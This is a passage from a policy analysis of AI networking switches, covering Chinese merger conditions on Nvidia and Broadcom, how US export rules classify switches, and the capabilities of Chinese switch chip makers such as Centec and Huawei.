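Two reports from 2020 suggest why China might have wanted such a promise. A semiconductor expert told Caixin that American restrictions might not greatly affect Mellanox's products, because its engineers developed them in Israel. Moving that work to the United States would have made it easier for Washington to claim authority over the results. The rumour about keeping research and development separate, which Akin Gump could not confirm, also fits this explanation. A confidential condition about the location of Mellanox's technology is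 therefore plausible, but neither source had seen one.

Huang's explanation is compatible with this. If Nvidia already planned to keep the engineers in Israel, the promise would have changed little for Nvidia in 2020, but a promise to a regulator is harder to abandon than a business plan. If the promise is one of the seven conditions, it probably still binds Nvidia, because SAMR has not announced that it has removed any of them.

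Engineers in Israel develop much of Nvidia's network technology. If the US government ordered Nvidia to add a limit on cluster size to its switch firmware, Nvidia might need those engineers to write the code, and the Israeli government could have a say. The US government might prefer to move the most sensitive parts, such as the keys that sign the firmware, to the United States, but nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows whether the agreement would allow that.

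### China's conditions on Broadcom

Broadcom has also made promises to China. In 2017, it bought Brocade, an American maker of Fibre Channel switches, which connect servers to storage. Broadcom already sold chips for these switches to Cisco, Brocade's main rival, and so knew some of Cisco's plans. China's Ministry of Commerce, which reviewed mergers until SAMR took over in 2018, approved the purchase after about seven months.

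The ministry required Broadcom to protect rivals' confidential information, keep Brocade's switches compatible with other companies' adapters, and not force customers to buy switches and adapters together. According to Akin Gump, these conditions last ten years, so they would end in 2027. The US Federal Trade Commission had also required Broadcom to keep Cisco's information away from Brocade's business, so Broadcom could satisfy both governments with much the same measures.

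Approval took longer for Broadcom's purchase of VMware, an American company whose software lets several operating systems share one server. Broadcom announced the deal in May 2022 and received SAMR's approval on November 21, 2023, six days after Presidents Biden and Xi met in California. The conditions again concerned bundling, compatibility and rivals' secrets. Broadcom may not force Chinese customers to buy VMware's software together with its own hardware, and the software must keep working with competing hardware. The European Commission had already obtained compatibility promises from Broadcom.

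| Purchase | Chinese approval | Products Broadcom or Nvidia may not force customers to buy together |
|---|---|---|
| Brocade, by Broadcom | August 2017 | Fibre Channel switches and adapters |
| Mellanox, by Nvidia | April 2020 | GPU accelerators and high-speed network equipment |
| VMware, by Broadcom | November 2023 | VMware's software and Broadcom's hardware |

China's conditions on Broadcom would interfere less with control over AI clusters than its conditions on Nvidia. They concern storage networks and server software, and do not require Broadcom to supply Tomahawk or Jericho chips to China. If Washington banned sales of those chips there, Broadcom would lose revenue but would not break the published terms of either merger. Nvidia promised to supply accelerators and network equipment, so an export ban on either conflicts with its promise.

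### Competition enforcement or trade leverage

SAMR had good competition reasons to impose the 2020 conditions. Nvidia had over 95% of China's GPU market, and Mellanox had over 80% of the Chinese market for dedicated network equipment. A senior executive at a cloud company told Caixin that he was not too concerned about forced bundling, but expected the purchase to make alternatives harder to find and weaken customers in negotiations. SAMR also imposed very similar terms on Infineon and Cypress, a German and an American company whose chips go mainly into cars, so it did not devise them specifically for Nvidia.

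Other authorities have also had concerns about Nvidia since then. Ni, in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, cites Bloomberg's reporting that the US Justice Department sought information about possible antitrust violations in 2024 and that France had also investigated the company. The European Commission's unconditional approval of the Mellanox purchase is evidence against such concerns, but regulators can reasonably disagree about a risk that has not yet materialised.

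Industrial policy was part of the review from the start. In chip mergers, SAMR consults China's industry ministry, its economic planning agency and the semiconductor industry association. Conventus Law reports that SAMR gives more weight to the views of the authorities and trade associations than to those of competitors and customers. The right to stockpile also makes more sense as protection against American export controls than as a remedy for bundling.

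The case opened in 2024 looks more like trade leverage, at least in part. SAMR opened it a week after new American controls, and announced its preliminary finding while Chinese and American officials were negotiating over tariffs in Madrid, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). China had opened an anti-dumping investigation the weekend before the finding. In November 2025, the White House said China had agreed, as part of a trade truce, to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies.

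Timing alone is fairly weak evidence, because the two countries have announced so many restrictions since 2022 that almost any date falls close to one. Nine months from opening a case to a preliminary finding is also not suspiciously fast. Nvidia's account of the violation is stronger evidence. If it is accurate, Nvidia could have avoided the violation only by breaking American law or by selling no GPUs to China, and neither would have helped competition there. A fine could raise the cost of American export controls, but it could not make Nvidia treat its rivals better.

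The conditions look mainly like competition enforcement, with some protection against export controls. The later case looks mainly like leverage, though that judgement would be weaker if SAMR published evidence of bundling or deliberate incompatibility.

The motive may matter little to a company planning a merger. Slaughter and May found that the conditions SAMR imposed in 2025 focused on maintaining supplies to China and access to markets. The firm also reports that SAMR is supervising existing conditions more closely and is more likely to call in mergers below the filing thresholds. A switch maker that expects to buy other companies therefore has a continuing reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

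### When two governments give opposite orders

The Mellanox conditions could conflict with most of the ways in which a government might use Nvidia's switches to limit clusters:

| Public condition | Measure it could conflict with |
|---|---|
| No forced bundling | Selling switches only together with Nvidia's accelerators, so that officials can count both |
| Supply on fair and equal terms | Refusing Chinese buyers, or selling them switches with fewer or slower ports |
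| Interoperability | Firmware that connects only approved accelerators |
| Open-source communication software | Withholding new versions, or making them closed so that users cannot remove a limit |
| Protection of rivals' information | Reports that reveal the plans of companies whose accelerators use Nvidia's network |

The supply condition matters most. Nvidia warned in its May 2026 quarterly filing that the US government may restrict high-speed interconnects to stop buyers from building large training clusters. A ban on selling such products to China would require Nvidia to withhold equipment it promised SAMR it would supply.

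Washington could try to avoid the charge of discrimination by requiring the same limit in every switch Nvidia sells, in China or elsewhere. But China has also objected to built-in controls. After American legislators proposed mandatory features for AI chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20, an accelerator Nvidia made for China, had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia said that it had none and that the government's questions discouraged customers from buying it. A switch that did contain a control, required by American law, would draw more suspicion.

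So far, Nvidia has obeyed Washington when the two governments disagreed. Its executives and most of its important customers are in the United States, and breaking export law can bring criminal charges. China has less leverage than it once did, because American controls have reduced the Chinese business that SAMR could punish. Customers with Chinese headquarters provided under 6% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, and Nvidia says it is effectively shut out of the Chinese market for data-centre computing.

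China could still hurt Nvidia in other ways. It could disrupt operations in Hong Kong, where Nvidia stores a substantial portion of its products and distributes them, and SAMR could delay a future acquisition as it delayed the Mellanox purchase. If the US government ever allowed large sales of accelerators to China again, Nvidia would have more revenue at risk, which would make SAMR's open case a stronger threat.

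The Chinese conditions would matter most for voluntary measures. If the US government asked Nvidia to slow its switches for certain Chinese buyers, or to report their orders, without a law requiring it, Nvidia could refuse without legal penalty. If it complied, it could not tell SAMR that it had no choice. A legal order would give Nvidia a much stronger reason to accept the risk in China, but it would still be an imperfect defence, because a 2021 Chinese law forbids organisations from helping to carry out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies.

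## What US export rules say about switches

US export law probably doesn't stop Nvidia and other American companies from selling most AI switches to Chinese buyers. It restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China but treats most switches as telecommunications equipment, which usually needs a licence only for certain buyers or uses.

### How the control list treats a switch

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Commerce Control List. The first digit of each entry's code gives its category: 3 for electronics, 4 for computers, and 5 for telecommunications and encryption. Each entry lists reasons for control, which determine where exports need a licence. Exports to China generally need one if the product is controlled for national security, but normally don't if it is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

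Entry 4A003.g seems to fit AI switches best. It covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 GB/s in one direction, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An 800 Gb/s port carries 100 GB/s, 50 times that threshold. The US controls equipment under this entry for national security reasons. An exception lets exporters ship it to many countries without a licence but does not apply to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

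However, the entry excludes network cards and connections inside a machine, and the list refers exporters to Category 5 for computer equipment used in telecommunications. The instructions for licence applications, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also apply Category 5 to computer equipment that performs local-network functions. In 2023, a company asked about parts for routers and switches that met the new limits for AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it would not classify a router or switch in Category 4.

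That answer concerned the limits for AI chips and was not a formal ruling on 4A003.g. It clearly fits Ethernet switches and probably InfiniBand ones, but NVSwitch is a harder case. The NVSwitches in a GB200 rack are internal parts, and the whole rack needs a licence because it contains restricted GPUs. Under NVLink Fusion, however, Nvidia could sell a switch tray separately for another company's accelerators. That tray would come closer to what 4A003.g covers, because its purpose is to make many accelerators work almost as one machine.

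Category 5 has separate parts for telecommunications and encryption. Ordinary network equipment belongs in entry 5A991, which is restricted only for anti-terrorism reasons. Equipment with strong encryption belongs in 5A002, a national security entry, unless it qualifies for an exemption. One exemption covers switches that use standard encryption only for administration, such as remote logins. A switch that uses Broadcom's Jericho4 to encrypt traffic between data centres would not qualify. Exporters can ship many 5A002 products to private Chinese companies under a licence exception for encryption, sometimes after the bureau reviews the product. Sales to government buyers may require a licence.

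| Product | Likely entry | Licence for an ordinary company in China? |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack with its NVSwitches | 4A090, for computers with restricted chips | Yes |
| NVSwitch tray sold separately | Unclear, possibly 4A003.g | Yes, if 4A003.g applies |
| Ethernet or InfiniBand switch that encrypts only administration | 5A991 | Usually no |
| Switch that encrypts the traffic it carries | 5A002, or 5A992 for mass-market products | Often no, sometimes after a review |
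| Switch chip sold separately | 5A991 or 3A991 | Usually no |

Exporters normally classify their own products, so some of these entries may be wrong for a particular model. Customers can look up classifications by part number on Nvidia's *Export Regulations* page and Broadcom's *GoClass*, and Cisco has a similar tool. In 2023, Broadcom listed a simpler Ethernet chip, which drives a single network port, under 5A991, but this is only indirect evidence of how it classifies its switch chips.

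Actual trade fits this reading of the rules. The Chinese cloud company Alibaba, for example, reportedly uses many routers built around Cisco's 51.2 Tb/s P200 chip. If fast switch chips needed the same licences as accelerators, Alibaba would probably have had much more trouble getting them.

### How link speed entered the chip rules and left them

In October 2022, the US government restricted AI chips partly by how fast they could exchange data. The new entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it could exchange at least 600 GB/s with chips other than its memory, counting both directions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The chip also had to exceed a threshold for computing power. Nvidia's A100 had exactly 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China with 400 GB/s, which put them below the limit without reducing their computing power for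 AI.

Switch chips easily exceeded the limit on link speed. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, with a capacity of 51.2 Tb/s, can move 12,800 GB/s counting both directions, 21 times the threshold. But it does almost no computing, so it did not meet the test's other condition.

Even a switch chip that does arithmetic falls far below the limits on computing power. To score a chip, the bureau in effect multiplies the trillions of operations it performs per second by the number of bits in each operation. An NVSwitch in a GB200 rack can receive up to 3.6 trillion bytes per second. If it added up every byte as an 8-bit number, its score would be about 29, while the lowest threshold in the 2023 version of the rule is 1,600.

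A less strict entry, 3A991.p, did cover chips based on link speed alone, starting at 150 GB/s, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*. A switch chip could have met that test, but the entry is an anti-terrorism control, so ordinary sales to China did not need a licence under it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from 3A090 in October 2023. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it cited public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. The bureau explained in the new rule that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones. It also stated in a reply to public comments that it had kept the link-speed test, but that is probably a mistake, since the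 new entry has no such test.

In its place, the bureau added a limit on performance density, which is roughly computing power divided by chip area, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller chips. Combining them also takes a fast network, so the bureau could have restricted switches for the same reason. It restricted more chips instead, including the A800 and H800.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It had much less computing power than the H100 but the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, which the revised rule no longer limited. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to Nvidia (2025), the government's stated reason was that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert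 them to one.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that this was already happening. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the institute wrote that a site where Tencent trained a large model contained H20s, very probably in breach of the supercomputer rules. The institute thought DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was probably in breach too.

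Nvidia's description of the April notice could cover switch chips if read literally. An NVSwitch in a GB200 rack carries 7,200 GB/s, eight times the H20's NVLink bandwidth. But the government sent the notice to Nvidia instead of changing the public rule, so outsiders can't check the wording. Nvidia doesn't seem to read the notice this way, because a year later it described export controls on its network products as only a possibility.

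Limits on link speed have also caused Nvidia trouble in China, where the market regulator, SAMR, appears to regard the company's sale of weaker products as discrimination against Chinese customers. There is disagreement over how low such a limit would have to be to hold back the training of large models.

The US government has since relaxed its policy on some accelerators. It began granting licences for certain H20 sales in August 2025. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify, among other things, that there is enough supply for American customers. By late April, NVIDIA had earned nothing from its H200 licences and did not know whether China would allow the chips in.

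### The withdrawn draft and Nvidia's warning

The Biden administration tried to control the worldwide spread of large clusters by regulating the accelerators in them. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* revised the controls on advanced AI chips and eased exports to approved data centres. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. The published regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful AI computers.

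In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft of a possible replacement, Freifeld (2026) reported. The draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

The draft's conditions depended on the size of the purchase. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the US government, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Purchases of 200,000 or more might have required investment in American data centres or security guarantees. The department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason, and an official told Reuters that all earlier discussions had been preliminary.

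Reuters and Bloomberg described the draft as a rule on AI chips. The department never published the text, so it is unclear whether the draft would also have covered switches. Switch orders could still have helped officials enforce it. A company could have split a large purchase among several subsidiaries to stay in a lower tier, but if one subsidiary ordered enough switches to connect all the accelerators, officials would have had reason to treat the purchases as a single cluster.

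Two months later, Nvidia warned investors that the government might restrict fast network links to make it harder for buyers to "create large clusters for frontier model training." The warning is weak evidence that officials were planning such a rule, because companies list many possible risks in their filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But it shows that Nvidia considered the idea plausible enough to mention.

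The same filing describes a way to limit clusters without a rule on switches. The government already uses conditions on some GPU licences to restrict how foreign companies can build large clusters and rent them out. Such a condition covers the whole cluster, whoever makes its switches. But it works only while the buyer needs American accelerators, whereas a rule on switches could also affect a company that uses accelerators from elsewhere.

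Congress has concentrated on accelerators and cloud services. In October 2025, the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced AI chips, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill. The proposed Remote Access Security Act could stop cloud companies from serving customers with a Chinese parent company. Washington does not appear to have adopted a specific rule on AI switches by early December 2026.

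### Buyers and uses that need a licence

A switch that can normally go to China without a licence may still need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, which names organisations that the US government considers a security or foreign policy concern. Exporters need a licence to supply most of them with any product subject to US export law, including an ordinary office switch. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and Inspur Group, whose businesses include servers and switches, has been on it since 2023.

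The licence requirement applies when a listed company is the buyer or another party to the sale. For some listed companies, the bureau has added footnote 4, which extends the requirement to many foreign-made products. These include products that someone else will use to make equipment the listed company has ordered.

The Entity List lets officials block a known buyer without restricting everyone else, but it works less well against a buyer that hides behind another company. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. Switches would be easier to obtain this way because most buyers don't need a licence for them and so have less to explain.

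Military buyers are another exception. Marvell warns its partners that products with certain classifications may need a licence if they are going to military users. This rule covers China, among other countries.

The rule on supercomputers comes closest to a limit on clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) expanded the controls on products for supercomputers in China. It defines a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 in single precision within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. In a 2023 explanation, the bureau described a typical supercomputer as thousands of processor cores in one place, joined by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet.

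An H100 can perform about 67 trillion double-precision calculations per second, so about 1,500 of them meet the threshold. That is far fewer than the 16,000 or more GPUs that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Connecting 1,500 GPUs in a two-layer network, with one port per GPU, takes about 70 of Nvidia's 64-port Quantum-2 switches. If the rule covered every switch in such a system, it could restrict most Chinese clusters large enough to train an advanced model.

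The definition has weaknesses, though. AI training relies mainly on lower precision, and chip designers can reduce double- and single-precision performance without losing much AI performance. An operator could also spread its racks over a larger volume, since longer cables would add little delay compared with the time spent in the switches.

It is also unclear which switches the rule covers. The rule applies to certain entries on the control list, including 5A002 and 5A992 for encryption, but appears to leave out 5A991, where many ordinary switches belong. The bureau's comments on storage equipment do not settle this. It wrote in its 2023 rule that a separate storage unit is not a component of a computer, but wrote in the next sentence that such a unit counts as a component for the supercomputer rule. A switch maker would have reason to ask for a formal answer.

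For the rule to apply, the seller must also know, or have reason to know, what the product is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters to evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business, but not to get a statement from every computer user in China. A builder that sends 70 switches to a customer's training site would find it hard to claim it didn't know their purpose, but one that sells them to a distributor with many customers might not know.

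### Switches designed or made abroad

TSMC makes most advanced switch chips in Taiwan, and engineers in Israel develop many of Nvidia's. US export rules do not automatically apply when a company ships these chips from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023 that the rules cover a foreign-made product outside the United States only if it contains more than a certain share of American content or meets the terms of a foreign direct product rule.

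The first test probably excludes most switches. For China, the usual limit is 25% of the product's value, and only American parts that would themselves need a licence count towards it. If a Broadcom chip needs no licence for China, it doesn't count, even if it makes up most of the switch's value.

A foreign direct product rule covers items that a company makes with American technology, or in a factory that depends on American equipment. The government limits each rule to certain products, buyers or uses. One covers advanced AI chips for China, another covers items for Chinese supercomputers, and a third covers companies marked with footnote 4 on the Entity List. An ordinary Ethernet switch for an ordinary Chinese cloud company seems to fit none of them. An Israeli start-up, or an American maker that ships from Asia, might therefore need no licence for that sale.

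The bureau could change this without new legislation by creating an entry for AI switch chips and adding it to a foreign direct product rule, as it did for accelerators in 2022. TSMC and nearly all advanced chip designers depend on American equipment or software, so the rule would apply to Israeli and South Korean chips as well as Broadcom's. The main difficulty would be writing a definition that covers AI switch chips but not the switch chips used in ordinary data centres.

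Rules for accelerators may already affect some foreign switch chips. In 2023, the bureau told chip factories to treat an order from a company headquartered in China as a warning sign if the design has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Such a chip is probably a restricted accelerator, so the factory should investigate before shipping it. A large switch chip with deep buffers, like Jericho4, could also fit the description. In January 2025, the government tightened these checks by presuming that most chips made on a 16-nanometre or newer process are restricted unless an approved company shows otherwise.

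Broader rules can cost American suppliers sales. One commenter told the bureau that extending the rules to less sensitive products would lead foreign companies to redesign their equipment to avoid American parts. The bureau refused to narrow the rules but said it would watch for this. The risk may be greater for Ethernet switches than for GPUs, because Ethernet is an open standard and a buyer can replace one maker's switches without rewriting its training software.

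### Enforcement against makers of network equipment

No public enforcement case appears to concern switches for an AI cluster. The best-known case in the wider industry involved ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2017, ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally sending American products to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In April 2018, the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and banned American companies from supplying it.

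ZTE depended heavily on American chips and announced within a month that its main operations had stopped. The government lifted the ban in July 2018, after ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its leadership. The case shows how quickly a ban can stop a network company that has no other source of chips. The ban also gave Chinese equipment makers a reason to find or design chips that the US government could not withhold.

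## China's own switch chips

A ban on selling AI switch chips to China would hold back large clusters there only until Chinese companies could supply enough good chips themselves. The fastest Chinese chip that any equipment builder can buy has a capacity of 25.6 Tb/s, a quarter that of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 (102.4 Tb/s). Chinese companies can make up much of that difference by using more chips.

### The designers

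Centec, in Suzhou, is China's main designer of merchant switch chips. Its two fastest chips carry 12.8 and 25.6 Tb/s, with ports of up to 800 Gb/s, according to 盛科通信's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), a summary of the company's annual report. The Chinese broker China Galaxy Securities (2026) reports that Centec was mass-producing the 25.6 Tb/s chip by June 2025. Customers then needed more than a year to design products around the two chips and had begun using them by September 2026, according to 东方财富网's *盛科通信：12.8T及25.6T高端交换芯片进入客户应用阶段 E781-64C交换机获进网许可* (2026).

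Centec does not name the outside foundries that make its chips. According to Galaxy, Chinese switch chips are made on a 7-nanometre process, which both TSMC and the Chinese foundry SMIC can offer. *以太网交换芯片国产替代先锋，Scaleup超节点需求正在爆发* (张, 2026) lists slow adoption of Chinese manufacturing processes as a risk for Centec, which suggests the company is moving production to China or plans to.

The US government put Centec on the Entity List in March 2023. In its November 2026 share prospectus, Centec warns that further sanctions could affect its suppliers' support for production. It has also begun licensing its chips to a partner that orders them from suppliers, sells them and pays Centec a royalty. Centec describes this as a way to diversify its sales, but a foundry that checked orders only for Centec's name could miss these chips.

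Huawei designs switch chips mainly for its own switches. In March 2026, Huawei (2026) announced a switch with 128 ports of 400 Gb/s, or 51.2 Tb/s in total. Huawei can't buy Broadcom chips without an American licence, so the switch probably uses Huawei's own chips, possibly several slower ones rather than a single 51.2 Tb/s chip. Huawei's switch business is also much bigger than Centec's. It sold $895 million of Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, according to IDC (2026), while Centec's revenue for all of 2025 was about $160 million.

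ZTE develops chips for its optical transport equipment, which carries data over long distances. A ZTE brochure describes a 20 Tb/s switch chip and plans for one above 40 Tb/s from 2026. H3C, another large Chinese switch brand, has designed a network processor, the Zhiqing 660, according to 东吴证券's *Switch芯片研究框架（一）* (2025). A network processor is more flexible than a switch chip but usually slower. H3C probably buys the chips for its fastest switches.

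| Designer | Fastest known product | Status | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centec | 25.6 Tb/s chip | Mass production by mid-2025, in customers' products by September 2026 | Unnamed outside foundries |
| Huawei | 51.2 Tb/s switch, probably with its own chips | Announced March 2026 | Not public |
| ZTE | 20 Tb/s chip for transport equipment | Successor above 40 Tb/s planned | Not public |
| H3C | Zhiqing 660 network processor | Listed by 2025 | Not public |
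| Broadcom, for comparison | 102.4 Tb/s chip | In volume production since March 2026 | TSMC |

Smaller companies make chips for connections inside and between servers. One of them, 众星微 in Wuxi, has shipped more than 800,000 chips, and Inspur, Lenovo, H3C and ZTE use them, according to the technology outlet 智东西 (2026). Many of these chips connect storage or let a server hold more devices, so the total can't be used to estimate how many AI clusters China could build.

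### Dependence on Broadcom

Chinese brands dominate sales of finished switches in China, but many of those switches contain American chips. The Financial Times reported that SASAC, China's regulator of state-owned companies, surveyed state-controlled data centres in 2026 and found that Broadcom switches could make up as much as 90% of the equipment in use. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports*, 2026). The figure presumably refers to switches that contain Broadcom's chips.

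The survey counted installed equipment, much of it several years old, but new purchases look different. In March 2026, the state-owned operator China Mobile held its first central tender for Ethernet switches that let machines read one another's memory directly. 张 reports that products classed as "self-controllable", a Chinese term for technology that foreigners can't cut off, made up 73.2% of the volume. Some were 51.2 Tb/s switches. The classification may still allow some foreign parts.

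Private cloud companies publish less about their suppliers. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs connected through Broadcom's Tomahawk 4 chips. Alibaba buys both American and Chinese chips, with Cisco's P200 in its routers and Centec's chips in some of its newest AI racks. Nvidia's share is probably falling, since state-backed data centres can no longer use its products. There seem to be no recent public figures for Marvell's share in China.

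Centec's market share is also hard to find. Investors still quote a figure from 2020, when it had 2.3% of the market for merchant chips with ports of 10 Gb/s or more. For 2025, 张 cites an estimate by the research firm LightCounting that Ethernet switch chips brought in about $4 billion worldwide. Centec's revenue was equivalent to about 4% of that, but its share of AI switch chips was probably lower, because its revenue includes some complete switches and many chips for offices and telephone companies.

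Centec's growth has sped up. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 1.14 billion yuan, 37% more than a year earlier. In August, it signed a contract worth more than 575 million yuan, half its 2025 revenue, according to 中财网's *盛科通信5.75亿大单落地 51.2T芯片与超节点双重爆发* (2026). The buyer is a distributor controlled by one of Centec's main shareholders, so the contract is weaker evidence of demand than an order from a cloud company would be. Brokers' forecasts of Centec's 2028 revenue range from about 1.3 billion yuan to 10.2 billion.

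### Why the chips are hard to copy

The basic job of a switch chip is well understood, and the Ethernet standard is public, but it is hard to build a single chip that does that job at 100 trillion bits per second.

Data enters and leaves a switch chip through serial links, circuits that send a stream of bits over a pair of wires. Each link on Broadcom's newest chips carries 200 Gb/s, according to the trade magazine CompoTech Asia (2026). The link uses four voltage levels, so each pulse represents two bits and lasts about 10 picoseconds, long enough for a signal to travel about 1.5 millimetres along a circuit board. The receiver has to distinguish the four levels after the board has blurred them. Engineers have to redesign much of this circuitry for each manufacturing process.

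ZTE describes links of 112 Gb/s, which carry about 100 Gb/s of useful data. A chip can reach 102.4 Tb/s with links of this speed, as one version of Tomahawk 6 does with 1,024 of them. But it needs more links than it would with faster ones, and these take up more of the chip's edge and require more wiring on the board.

Fast switch chips are also very large, because they need many links as well as memory for tables and waiting packets. A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, for example, 67% of 400-square-millimetre chips would be free of defects in a simple model, but only 45% of 800-square-millimetre ones. A 3-nanometre process fits far more circuits into the same area than a 7-nanometre one and uses less power. Chinese designers could instead join several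 smaller chips in one package, but moving data between them would use extra power.

Mistakes in switch chip design are expensive. Centec (盛科通信) says a switch chip has hundreds of features that must work together at full speed, and that developers may have to pay for several trial production runs. The chip must also work with other companies' switches, network cards and optical modules, and customers may use it for eight to ten years. Centec spent 59% of its revenue on research and development in 2025, or about $95 million, and made a loss. It wants to raise 4.8 billion yuan (nearly $700 million), with about two-thirds for its next generation of switch chips. One advanced chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars to design, so that money might pay for one or two.

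Galaxy expects software to take longer to replace than hardware, because builders have years of experience with Broadcom's development kit and reference designs. That is probably true for banks and telephone companies, which use many features and have few engineers to test a new supplier's software. The problem is smaller for an AI cluster at Alibaba or Tencent. Such a network needs fewer features, and an operator that runs SONiC can keep most of its software when it changes chips.

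Broadcom announced its own 25.6 Tb/s chip, also made on a 7-nanometre process, in December 2019. China is therefore about five and a half years behind, counting from that announcement to mass production of Centec's chip. Galaxy puts the gap at two generations of two years each, but Broadcom has recently taken closer to three years per generation.

### Building with slower chips

Halving the number of ports per chip cuts the maximum size of a two-layer network to a quarter. If the cluster still fits in two layers, the operator needs twice as many chips. If it needs a third layer, each connection uses five switch ports instead of three, so the operator needs about 3.3 times as many chips (2 × 5/3).

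The table applies this to a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, about the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Each accelerator gets 800 Gb/s through four parallel networks, with 200 Gb/s on each.

| Chip capacity | Ports of 200 Gb/s | Most accelerators in two layers | Layers needed | Switch chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102.4 Tb/s | 512 | 131,072 | 2 | 375 |
| 51.2 Tb/s | 256 | 32,768 | 2 | 750 |
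| 25.6 Tb/s | 128 | 8,192 | 3 | 2,500 |
| 12.8 Tb/s | 64 | 2,048 | 3 | 5,000 |

The operator can avoid the third layer by copying Microsoft's Fairwater design, which uses eight parallel networks of 100 Gb/s each. If a 25.6 Tb/s chip can be split into 256 ports, two layers can connect up to 32,768 accelerators, and the 16,000-accelerator cluster needs 1,500 chips, four times as many as with Tomahawk 6. Clusters of more than 32,768 accelerators still need a third layer.

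Switches are a small part of a cluster's cost. 张 cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's Spectrum-X switches account for about 3.5% of the cost of a 10,000-GPU H100 cluster. At the same price per switch, using 6.7 times as many would add only about 20% to the total. Slower switches should be cheaper, but a third layer also needs 50% more cables and optical modules, uses more power and adds more parts that can fail.

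ByteDance's 2024 cluster connected more than 10,000 GPUs through three layers of Tomahawk 4 switch chips, each with the same 25.6 Tb/s capacity as Centec's best chip today. Training on that scale therefore no longer requires a switch chip that only Western companies can design.

In March 2026, Alibaba presented a 102.4 Tb/s switch with four Chinese 25.6 Tb/s chips, each serving a separate parallel network. The switch has the same total capacity as a Tomahawk 6 switch, but it can't support networks as large. Each chip has 128 ports of 200 Gb/s, so two layers of these switches can connect 8,192 accelerators, a sixteenth as many as two layers of Tomahawk 6 switches. To make one switch behave as if it had a single 102.4 Tb/s chip, Alibaba would need 12 of the smaller chips, because two-thirds of their ports would be taken up connecting the chips to one another.

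### Chinese scale-up designs

China's accelerators are individually weaker than Nvidia's best, so Chinese companies have a strong reason to connect more of them closely, in systems they call supernodes. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 accelerators through Huawei's own switch chips, shows that a large scale-up system can work without Western switches.

Alibaba's Panjiu AL128 holds 128 to 144 accelerators in a double-width rack, with one layer of switches between them. Centec's 12.8 and 25.6 Tb/s chips are already in volume use in Alibaba's supernodes, according to 中财网's *盛科通信高端交换芯片放量 AI超节点加速落地* (2026), which summarises a broker's note. Brokers have an incentive to present shares they recommend favourably, but Centec itself has also said that customers are starting to use the chips, which supports the broker's claim.

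Systems from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei have four to eight accelerators per switch chip, according to 中财网. With 25.6 Tb/s chips, each accelerator gets 3.2 to 6.4 Tb/s in each direction, compared with 7.2 Tb/s in Nvidia's GB200 rack. Chinese switch chips can therefore come close to the GB200 rack's bandwidth per accelerator, but not to that of the newer Vera Rubin.

Alibaba's other design, UPN512, would be harder to build with current Chinese chips. It connects 512 accelerators by optical fibre through a single layer of Ethernet switches, and Alibaba Cloud's *UPN512技术架构白皮书v1.0* (2025) describes expanding it to about a thousand. Every switch chip needs a port for every accelerator. A 25.6 Tb/s chip has only 256 ports at 100 Gb/s each, so Alibaba would need a foreign chip or the next generation of Chinese chips.

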